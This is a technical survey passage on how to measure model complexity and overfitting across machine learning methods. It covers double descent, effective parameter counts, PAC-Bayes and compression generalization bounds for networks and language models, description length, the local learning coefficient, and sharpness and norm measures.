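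Janson and colleagues' more realistic example has 50 observations and 15 variables, and the method searches for the best-fitting subset of a given size. For several subset sizes, the effective degrees of freedom exceeded 15, the exact number for a regression on all 15 variables. They tried a few data sets before finding one where this was pronounced, so the example shows that it can happen in ordinary-looking data but not how often it does. They also prove that the effective degrees of freedom can grow without limit whenever a method picks the closest fit from a non-convex set of possible predictions, meaning that a straight line between two predictions in the set can pass outside it. Trees and neural networks of limited size generally have such sets.

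### Every interpolator scores *n*

When a model interpolates, each training prediction has a weight of 1 on its own label and 0 on all the others, so the trace is *n*. The covariance definition also gives *n* for any method, because the covariance of a label with itself is σ².

Curves that interpolate the same readings can differ in how well they predict. Instead of the fourth-degree polynomial, we could join the five readings with straight segments. Both curves have zero training error and exactly five effective parameters, but the segments predict much better halfway between the readings. If we also average over new coin tosses in the training readings, the expected error there is 1.5 for the segments and 2.18 for the polynomial.

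Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the classical count is correct when error is measured on new readings at the training inputs. Every interpolator then has the same expected error, twice the noise variance, because it has copied the noise in the training data and the new readings contain fresh noise of the same size. Interpolators differ in expected error only at new inputs, which is where people use them.

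### Double descent

This limitation became important with work on models far larger than their data sets. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of model with squared loss on standard data sets, including MNIST. They increased each model's size past the interpolation point, where it can just fit all the training data, and plotted the test error. In each case the test error fell, rose to a peak around that point, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

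How they increased the size turned out to be important, and it differed between methods.

| Method | What grew up to the peak | What grew after it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on random features | Number of features, up to *n* | Number of features beyond *n* |
| Decision trees | Leaves in one tree, up to 2,000 | Number of trees, from 1 to 20 |
| Gradient boosting | Rounds of boosting | Number of boosted models averaged |
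| Neural networks | Hidden units, starting from the trained weights of a smaller network | Hidden units, starting from random weights |

The random features are waves of random frequency and direction, evaluated on each image and combined by an ordinary regression. With fewer features than images, the regression has one best fit, but with more, infinitely many fits have zero training error. Belkin and colleagues used the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. The peak occurs when the number of features equals the number of images, because only one fit then passes through every point, and it may have to bend wildly to do so, as the fourth-degree polynomial does with five parameters and five readings. With more features, the minimum-norm solution can be smoother. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) also shows a second descent with polynomials, by fitting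 degrees from 1 to 50 to a small sample.

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the pattern in deep networks. In an experiment described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong, for up to 4,000 passes over the data. Double descent appeared both as the networks got larger and as a single network trained longer. They placed the peak where the number of training examples is close to the largest number that the training procedure can fit almost exactly. More data can therefore hurt. As Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, the peak occurs when a model is barely able to fit its training set, and adding examples can push a model that was comfortably past that point back to it.

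Double descent depends heavily on the training conditions. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the effect in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments was strongest when they added wrong labels and weaker when they stopped training early. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that a peak in test error is not universal in deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models or image transformers improve with size, and suggests early stopping and the training algorithm as possible reasons. Even so, double descent rules out raw parameter count as a general measure of overfitting, because models of three different sizes can have the same test error, and adding parameters near the peak can either raise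 or lower it.

### Moving the peak

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argued that the second descent in trees, boosting and regression comes from plotting two kinds of growth on one axis. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments and varied each kind of growth separately. With a fixed number of trees, test error either followed a U-shape or fell and leveled off as the trees got more leaves. With a fixed number of leaves, it fell and leveled off as they added trees. The peak appeared only where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it. Boosting gave the same result.

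Curth and colleagues proved that when a regression on random features has more features than images, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step compresses all the features into *n* new ones, one per image, without using the labels, and the second runs an ordinary regression on those. This leaves two things to vary, the number of compressed features and the number of raw features used to build them. With 10,000 images and 50,000 raw features, the regression still fits only 10,000 numbers, and the extra 40,000 raw features improve the compressed ones. By alternating between increasing the two, Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, and also second descents in models that never interpolate.

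Their second step was a new count. For a method that predicts with weights $s_i(x)$ on the training labels, the effective number of parameters on a set of *m* inputs is

$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

This can be calculated at new inputs as well as at the training inputs. It is low for a model that spreads its weight over many labels, which averages out their noise, and high for one that relies on a few labels or on large positive and negative weights that partly cancel. It is 20 at any input for 5 nearest neighbors on 100 points. It can differ from the trace. The ridge regression above has 1.5 effective parameters by the trace and 1.08 by this formula. The table applies the formula to the five readings, with the four midpoints as the new inputs.

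| Method | Effective parameters at the training inputs | Effective parameters at the midpoints | Expected error at the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloped straight line | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Straight segments joining the readings | 5 | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 5.9 | 2.18 |

At the midpoints the two interpolators are easy to distinguish. Curth and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. In regression on random features, the effective parameter count at the training inputs stays at *n* after the peak, while the count at the test inputs falls. When they plotted test error against the count at the test inputs, the second descent folded back over the first, giving a U-shaped curve. The same happened for trees and boosting.

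The result follows partly from how the count is defined. In the table, the last column is exactly 1 plus a fifth of the column before it, because for a method without bias the new count is the variance of the predictions, rescaled. Test error is noise plus squared bias plus variance, so a count based on variance has to track it unless differences in bias disrupt the relationship. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such measures define complexity through the generalization error and so can never show a double descent. This objection is too strong for Curth and colleagues' count, which leaves out bias, but it does make the U-shape less surprising. The count is still useful because it needs test inputs but no test labels. In one boosting example, Curth and colleagues used it to choose well among models that all had zero training error,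 though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### How far this reaches into deep learning

Curth and colleagues left double descent in deep networks unexplained because a deep network does not predict with a weighted sum of training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) applies their effective parameter count to small networks. Training consists of many small changes to the weights. If each change is small enough, its effect on the predictions is almost linear, and with squared loss the effects add up to a weighted sum of the training labels plus a contribution from the random starting weights.

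When networks with one hidden layer were trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, their test error showed double descent as width increased. Effective parameters at the training inputs kept rising with width, while those at the test inputs fell once the networks had passed the interpolation threshold, as in regression. The two counts also diverged during grokking, in which a network's test error improves long after it has fitted its training data perfectly.

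This supports the reinterpretation for networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and small training steps. The method needs the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues think is likely to take too much computation for extremely large networks. They did not test it on the well-known ResNet-18 curves from deep double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains those curves with another count, effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine closely. It rises until a ResNet-18 interpolates and then falls along with the test error. The paper reports the same pattern for a linear model. Curth and colleagues had argued that a related count, based on the curvature of the training loss, does not fall after the peak in linear regression, so the two accounts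 conflict on the simplest case.

### Random test inputs

Patil and colleagues took a different route to a count for any model. They noticed that the classical definition amounts to a matching exercise. Measure how much the training error flatters a model on new readings at the old inputs, then find the ordinary regression that its training error flatters equally. The number of parameters in that regression is the model's effective degrees of freedom. They kept the matching but drew new inputs at random from the same source. For a regression with *d* independent features and normally distributed inputs, the gap between test and training error is then

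$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

The second term explodes as *d* approaches *n*. Any model's gap corresponds to one value of *d* between 0 and *n* − 1.

The "emergent" version of this measure uses the model's actual gap on the task. The "intrinsic" version uses the gap when the model is trained on labels that are pure noise, so it measures only how readily the model fits noise. The table gives the intrinsic version for minimum-norm regression on 100 examples with independent, normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1.

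| Features | Classical count | Gap on pure noise | Count with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 10.9 | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 12.1 | 91 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 58 |
| 300 | 100 | 1.5 | 50 |

Fitting noise can harm a regression with 300 features about as much as one with 50, in which case the larger model's effective parameter count is 50. In Patil and colleagues' forest experiment, which used 2,000 examples, the effective count fell as they added trees past the interpolation threshold, and it generally stayed far below 2,000.

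This definition needs only errors, so it covers every kind of model and is unaffected by reparameterization. It therefore meets the first two of the four requirements for a common measure, but it has trouble with the third. For example, one model might be the exact truth, and another might match the truth everywhere except at the 100 training inputs, where it copies the noisy labels. Their test errors are practically the same, but the emergent count is 0 for the first and about 38 for the second, since an interpolator's gap is never smaller than the noise variance.

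The count also did not indicate which method would predict best. Patil and colleagues compared ridge regression, nearest neighbors and random forests on one scale, with 200 examples and 100 inputs. On data that suited ridge regression, the best-tuned ridge model had the lowest test error but a much higher count than the best-tuned nearest-neighbor model. On data that suited forests, the best forest had the lowest test error but a much higher count than either of the others.

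The emergent version is also circular as a predictor of test error, because computing it requires an estimate of the test error, for instance by cross-validation. It also requires an estimate of the noise level, for which Patil and colleagues suggest the error of the best available model. An interpolator has zero training error, so the gap equals its test error, and the count is an increasing, nonlinear function of that error. Allerbo and Schön's objection therefore holds exactly among interpolators, where test error must rise with this count.

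### Two rulers, two verdicts

Allerbo and Schön proposed a measure of complexity that does not depend on error. It compares the internal features that a model computes for different inputs. If two inputs have features pointing in nearly the same direction, the model has little freedom to treat them differently. The measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the features of two inputs. It ranges from 0 for a model that must give every input the same answer to 1 for a model that can treat every input separately. For *k*-nearest neighbors with *n* points, it is 1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which gives 0.96 for 5 neighbors and 100 points.

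When Allerbo and Schön repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments, double descent appeared again for random features and random forests but not for neural networks and gradient boosting. For the networks on MNIST, the second descent had begun exactly where the original experiment switched from inherited to random starting weights, so they suspect it was an artifact of the switch. On CIFAR-10, they initialized every network the same way and still saw double descent in the number of hidden units. It disappeared when they plotted test error against their own complexity measure, because the largest networks were less complex by that measure than smaller ones.

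For forests and random features, this contradicts Curth and colleagues, who found that the second descent disappears under their measure. In one comparison with 20 examples and a single input, adding trees to a random forest raised Allerbo and Schön's measure and Patil and colleagues', lowered Curth and colleagues', and made the classical count rise and then fall. Whether double descent is real thus depends on the measure of complexity, and no fact about the forest determines which measure is right.

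Allerbo and Schön's measure also fails the second requirement when they apply it to networks, where the features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. A one-unit network that computes *v*(*wx* + *b*) gives the same outputs with *v* = *w* = *b* = 1 as with *v* = 0.1 and *w* = *b* = 10. For the inputs 0 and 1, the measure is 0.25 with the first set of weights and 0.00005 with the second.

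### Boosted trees and neural networks

On tables of data, such as house prices with the size and location of each house, gradient-boosted trees still often beat neural networks, which makes the pair a good test for any common scale. Jeffares and colleagues showed that the two have the same mathematical form, in which each step corrects the prediction by a weighted sum of the model's current errors on the training examples. They differ in the weights, which statisticians call a kernel. A tree's weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for any input, whereas a network's weights have no such limits and can become very large for inputs unlike the training data.

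To test whether this matters, they ranked the test examples of standard data sets by distance from the center of the data, then built test sets with increasing shares of examples from the most distant tenth. On a housing data set, the trees had lower error than the network even when the test set had none of these distant examples. As their share grew, the network's error rose faster than the trees'. The network's largest kernel weights also grew relative to those in training, while the trees' weights stayed steady.

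This comparison is about how kernel weights behave, and it does not give each model a parameter count. Patil and colleagues' scale could give a count for each, but only after someone had estimated both models' test errors, and those estimates would already show which model was better.

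## Error bounds and description length in theory

A generalization bound is a formula that uses a trained model and its training data to compute a number that the model's true error will probably not exceed. Unlike Patil and colleagues' scale, it requires no test data.

### What a bound guarantees

Most bounds add a penalty to the training error. "95% confidence" refers to the random draw of the training set. If many people each drew a training set from the same source and computed the bound, at most about 5% of them would get a bound below their model's true error. Most bounds also assume that new data will come from the same source as the training set, so they don't cover distribution shift.

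The simplest bound applies when training picks one model from a finite list *H* that somebody wrote down beforehand. The penalty is a Hoeffding margin widened to cover the whole list at once:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here |*H*| is the length of the list, *n* is the number of examples and δ is the allowed chance of failure, 0.05 for 95% confidence. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples the penalty is about 15, so the error bound is about 1,500%. Researchers call a bound vacuous when, like this one, it is no lower than the error rate from guessing.

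Counting the settings of the weights gives a loose bound, because many settings give the same answers. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is instead the size of the largest set of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Under the VC bound, with high probability and for every model in the family at once, the gap between true and training error is at most about the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. For straight lines and 50,000 examples, that square root is under 0.01.

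*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the square root of weights over examples is about 4.5, and a bound that large is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. Dziugaite and Roy's own networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best upper limits they could find for the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

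Better constants would not fix this, because the VC dimension depends only on the model family, not on the result of training. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and trained another of the same size on random labels. Both fitted their training data almost perfectly. The first got 1.8% of test images wrong and the second 50.8%, but the VC figure was 26 million for both.

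### PAC-Bayes and its prior

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on the solution that training found. They concern a randomized model, which draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution *Q* for each prediction. Usually *Q* is a cloud around the trained weights. A second distribution *P*, the prior, has to be fixed before anyone sees the training data. One standard version, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, is

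$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat{R}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Take 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and a divergence of 5,000 nats. The logarithm is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5000 + 13.8 + 2}{99{,}999}} \approx 0.22$$

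Halving this would take about four times as many examples or a quarter of the divergence.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If *Q* is the same curve, the weight adds nothing to the divergence. If *Q* is instead centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds 2.3 nats. A million such weights would give a penalty of about 4.8, so a useful bound is possible only if most weights can vary freely without hurting the predictions. In Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 per weight.

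The divergence also depends on the choice of prior. With a prior ten times as wide, the same pinned-down weight adds 4.1 nats instead of 2.3. Two architectures can't share a prior over weights, since a distribution over 471,000 weights gives no probability to a network with 2.4 million weights or to a decision tree. If one model has a divergence of 5,000 nats and another 6,000, the difference may therefore come from the models or from their priors. Replacing two consecutive weights of 1 with weights of 0.1 and 10 leaves their combined effect unchanged, but under the original prior the weight of 10 adds at least 50 nats, however loosely the data pin it down.

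### Bounds tight enough to be informative

Dziugaite and Roy got the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 digit images in the ordinary way, then replaced each one with a probability distribution over weights and adjusted its center and width to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random starting weights, which are independent of the data. The error bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, while networks drawn from these distributions got about 3% of test images wrong. The 16% bound, for the 600-unit network, comes from a sharper version of the formula; the version above would have given about 24%. On random labels the divergence rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

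The bounds did not help much in choosing between architectures. All the randomized networks had test errors between 3.2% and 3.5%, but their bounds varied by six percentage points, and the network with the most weights had the highest bound.

Lotfi and colleagues used a single compressed network instead of a cloud of weight settings. They trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix mapped to all the weights, then rounded these numbers to a few levels and compressed them into a short file. Their prior gives shorter files a higher probability, so the file's length replaces the divergence in the bound. Their best bound on MNIST came from a network that fitted into 0.38 kilobytes.

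| Data set | Bound, prior fixed before any data | Bound, prior built from part of the training data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the much better bounds in the third column explain little, because nearly all the learning happens while the first part of the data shapes the prior, and the rest then works like an ordinary held-out test. The bounds in the second column cover all of the learning, but for ImageNet they guarantee little more than that the network beats guessing. The bounds also depend heavily on the starting point treated as given. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%.

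Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that these compression bounds are tight for the wrong reason. In their tests, the compressed network's training error was large and grew with the number of examples until it was close to its test error, while the divergence stayed almost flat and hardly differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound then mostly measures how much the compression damaged the network. The training error is stronger evidence than the flat divergence, which is partly to be expected if the number of adjustable values is held fixed, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose that number separately for each data set.

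Language models raise another problem because their usual loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves it by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss. The paper measures loss in bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The best bound for a GPT-2-sized model was 12.12 bits, but that model was heavily compressed and often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary version had a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on sparse internal features instead of weights and gets 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, barely better than guessing.

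The next step was to count tokens, instead of whole documents, as data points. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) did this for public LLaMA2 models with their weights rounded to about two bits each, using a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The upper bound on how often a model's first guess at the next token is wrong was 47.5% for the 7-billion-weight model, 47.9% for 13 billion and 58.3% for 70 billion. The largest model has the highest bound, although it fits the text best, because its weights add roughly 20 points to the bound, compared with about 6 for the smallest model.

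These bounds also apply only to new continuations of passages already in the data, not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most passages have many possible continuations, and that an approximation of the quantity they bound closely tracks how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a bound for the rounded model does not necessarily hold for the original.

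The tightest recent results are for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a model with 4 billion weights and trained it on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. They then trained a second copy to imitate the fine-tuned model while changing very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 6% to 11% below the compressed copy's accuracy and 9% to 51% above the original model's. Only the change needs a short description, because the original weights are treated as given. Strictly, the guarantee requires that the original model had not seen the training questions, which is hard to check for a model trained on web text.

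### Three limits on what theory can do

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, challenged the method behind most bounds. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every model in some set at once. The VC bound uses the whole model family as this set, while later bounds use a smaller one, such as models with small weights. They first found that some of these later bounds grew with more data. On MNIST, with updates based on one example at a time, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights kept moving further from where they started. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

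They then built a case where the method must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class, plus a large number *D* of pure noise coordinates. A simple linear classifier learns the right signal, but also adds up the noise from its training examples. If *D* is 1,000 times *n*, the signal in a new input contributes 4 toward the right answer and the noise contributes a random amount of about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the noise matches what the classifier stored and contributes about +32. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example changes that contribution to about −32, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

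The flipped data set is as likely to be drawn as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires every classifier that training might produce to have similar errors on the source and on every typical data set, including the flipped one. Its bound on the gap is therefore nearly 1, although the actual gap is nearly 0. The bound stays nearly 1 even for a set of classifiers that all have a tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that they trained to distinguish points on two spheres.

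Nagarajan and Kolter's result is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It covers only bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, though they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, reduce to such bounds. They leave open whether uniform convergence might work when training penalizes large weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes later analyses that recover uniform convergence in similar problems by studying a substitute for the trained model or restricting the problem. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the stored noise leaves a classifier with a good bound, and they suggest that compression and randomization may do something similar to real networks. That would explain why the informative bounds are for altered networks.

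In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any error bound could be tight in every case. Suppose a model is trained on half of a fixed collection of images that could carry any yes-or-no labels. In one case, the model labels all the images correctly, so its true error is 0. In the other, it fits the training half but does no better than chance on the rest, so its error over the whole collection is about 1/4. The trained model and the training data can be identical in both cases, so any error estimate computed from them alone is off by at least about 1/8 in one case. Gastpar and colleagues proved that such failures affect a large share of the combinations of training method and data source.

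Knowing the training method helps but doesn't remove the problem. Gastpar and colleagues show that if a method does well on some part of a rich enough family, no formula can estimate its error closely for every data source. In one of their examples, there are 11 possible labels and the true error is either 0 or about 0.91. For learning methods with a built-in preference for part of the family, no estimate comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, while picking one of the two values at random does so 50% of the time.

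They show that a measure computed only from a model and its training data needs an assumption about which data are likely. The result does not apply to test error, which uses new data. It also does not show that a particular bound is loose on a particular data set, and they acknowledge that others may doubt whether their definitions fit the bounds people use.

David Wolpert proved in his no-free-lunch theorem that no learning method beats another on unseen inputs when every possible labeling of those inputs counts equally. Suppose three inputs are unseen and each could be a yes or a no. There are eight possible sets of labels, and whatever a model predicts, it gets 1.5 of the three wrong on average over the eight. For any number of unseen inputs, a model gets half of them wrong on average.

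Lotfi and colleagues (2022) give the usual reply, that real data are highly structured. They tested this by destroying the structure of CIFAR-10. When they shuffled the pixels, a network designed for images lost its advantage over a plain one. When they shuffled the labels, any network that fitted the data needed a longer file than the data themselves, and every bound was 100%. A counting argument also shows that fewer than one in a thousand of all possible labelings of 50,000 images can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short descriptions. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over labelings that look random. The reply is convincing for the data people collect, but it doesn't provide a way to measure structure.

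### Description length

Description length is the strongest theoretical candidate for a universal measure, because any model and any data set can be written down in bits. Suppose we want to send somebody the yes-or-no labels of 50,000 images that they already have. Sending the labels one by one takes 50,000 bits. We could instead send a 10,000-bit model that gets 2% of the labels wrong, plus about 7,100 bits to identify the errors, for a total of about 17,100. A model that memorized random labels would save nothing, because its description would have to contain them. By this definition, a model overfits when describing it takes more bits than it saves on the data. The definition doesn't depend on weights, so it also applies to decision trees and nearest neighbors.

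The total description length depends on the code, and Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove that dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the sequence itself, or longer. François Chollet's definition of intelligence draws on the same theory.

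Programs need a programming language, and the invariance theorem says how much the choice matters. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses a *V* interpreter written in *U*. Putting it in front of any program in *V* gives a program in *U* with the same output. The interpreter has the same length whatever *x* is, so that length becomes negligible for long enough data.

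At realistic sizes the constant can matter a lot. A 100,000-bit interpreter takes up only 12.5 kilobytes, but it is twice as long as the 50,000 labels sent one by one. If one model totals 17,000 bits and another 19,000, the theorem doesn't rule out a language that reverses their order. Dziugaite and Roy's divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, well below the size of such an interpreter. One could even design a language with a particular trained network built in, so that a single command produces it. For trillions of tokens the constant is negligible next to the data, but it can still change which of two models has the shorter total when the totals are close.

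No program can compute *K* for every input. A compressed file only shows that *K* is no larger than the file, and a better compressor may turn up later. The best MNIST compression bound rested on a file of 6.23 kilobytes until Lotfi and colleagues produced one of 0.38 kilobytes. Their 2023 paper treats the network's architecture as given, so the file contains only the weights. This is convenient for a bound, but the file's size then leaves out part of the difference between two architectures.

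Which model size does best also depends on the purpose of the measure. The same paper compared GPT-2-style models of different sizes trained on the same text. Smaller models had the best bounds on classification error, while much larger ones needed the fewest total bits to encode the model and text together.

### Sending the labels in order

There is a way to measure description length without writing down the weights. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have the images and the same training program. The sender transmits the first label, and both train on it. The model's probabilities then determine the code for the second label, both train on the first two, and so on. A label to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so the total is

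$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all earlier examples})$$

In sequential, or prequential, coding, the receiver does not need to be sent the weights, because it can reproduce them by running the same training program. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied this method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) and found that it compressed the labels of standard image sets far better than methods that encode the weights.

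Suppose the model ignores the mangoes' color and softness and predicts "good" with probability (*g* + 1)/(*k* + 2) after *g* good mangoes out of *k*. If the first eight mangoes are all good, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so the labels take 3.2 bits to encode instead of 8. If four are good and four are bad, the labels take 9.3 bits in any order, more than the 8 bits needed to send them directly.

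Because the model predicts each label before seeing it, sequential coding amounts to a running held-out test. It works for any method that gives probabilities and depends only on predictions, so it meets the first two of the four requirements for a common measure. The third is harder to meet, because the total adds up performance at every stage of training. Suppose model A needs 1 bit per label for the first 10,000 labels and 0.1 after that, while model B needs 0.2 throughout. After 50,000 labels, A has used 14,000 bits and B only 10,000, but A is the better model from then on.

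Comparisons across data sets remain difficult too. If one mango in eight is bad for hidden reasons, no code can average less than 0.54 bits per mango in the long run, whereas a clean data set has no such lower limit. The total code length also depends on the order of the examples, and retraining after every label takes so much computation that researchers send the labels in blocks.

### The local learning coefficient

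Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory estimates description length from the shape of the loss around a trained model. Near the solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With two independent weights and squared loss, the region is a disc or an ellipse, and dividing ε by 100 divides its area by 100, so λ is 1. Each ordinary weight contributes one half.

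If the data require two weights in a row to multiply to 6, then 2 and 3 work, as do 1 and 6, and the region is a thin band along a curve. Dividing ε by 100 divides the band's width by only 10, so λ is 1/2 and the two weights count as one. λ is the same everywhere along the curve, so unlike the PAC-Bayes divergence, it does not change when one pair of weights is swapped for another on the curve.

A good code for the data needs about λ ln *n* nats beyond the fit itself, which links λ to description length. With 50,000 examples, two independent weights take about 10.8 nats and the pair in a row about 5.4. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) proves that a similar code exists for neural networks. It sends the model first and then the data, and for large data sets its extra length involves the local learning coefficient. The paper also compares the coefficient with practical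 ways of compressing networks. The result gives some theoretical support to the idea that a network is simple if it compresses well.

But the formula is for very large *n* and leaves out slower-growing terms, which raises the same difficulty as the constant in the invariance theorem. For large networks, researchers can only estimate λ, by moving the weights around near the solution and measuring how much the loss rises. The estimate can depend on how far and how fast the weights move, so it may change when the same network is parameterized differently, even though λ itself does not. A nearest-neighbor classifier has no trained weights to vary, so the coefficient is not defined for it.

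## Norms, margins and sharpness tested on thousands of networks

Like the local learning coefficient, dozens of simpler quantities can be computed from just a trained network and its training data. Some come from error bounds that are too loose to be useful as bounds but can still rank networks correctly. Since 2019, several groups have trained large numbers of networks and compared each quantity with the generalization gap to test whether it ranks the networks correctly.

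### Four measures and a one-neuron network

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Large weights let a network's output change abruptly between similar inputs. They also increase the divergence term in a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is centered on zero.

To compute the path norm, we multiply the weights along every route from an input to an output, square the products, add them up and take the square root. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units. The route through one unit has weights 1 and 3, and the route through the other has weights 2 and 1. The products are 3 and 2, so the path norm is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6.

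An example's margin is the score a classifier gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, the margin is 2. Researchers usually summarize a training set by a low percentile of its margins. They use the inverse of that percentile as the measure, so a higher value should go with worse generalization.

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. We can average the rise over random changes or search for the direction that raises the loss most. For very small changes, both versions depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures average curvature, and its largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the worst direction.

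Two of these measures break down on a network with one neuron and two weights, $f(x) = a \cdot \text{relu}(bx)$, where relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The only training example is *x* = 1 with the right answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive *b*, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Wherever *ab* = 1, the fit is perfect, the diagonal second derivatives are $b^2$ and $a^2$, and the Hessian trace is their sum, $a^2 + b^2$.

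| | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for any positive *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Hessian trace with changes scaled to each weight | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well, but one looks fifty times as sharp as the other. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to sharpness in 2017. It applies to any relu network, since we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the output. A common fix, shown in the last row, is to change each weight in proportion to its size. The trace then becomes $2a^2b^2$, which is 2 for both networks.

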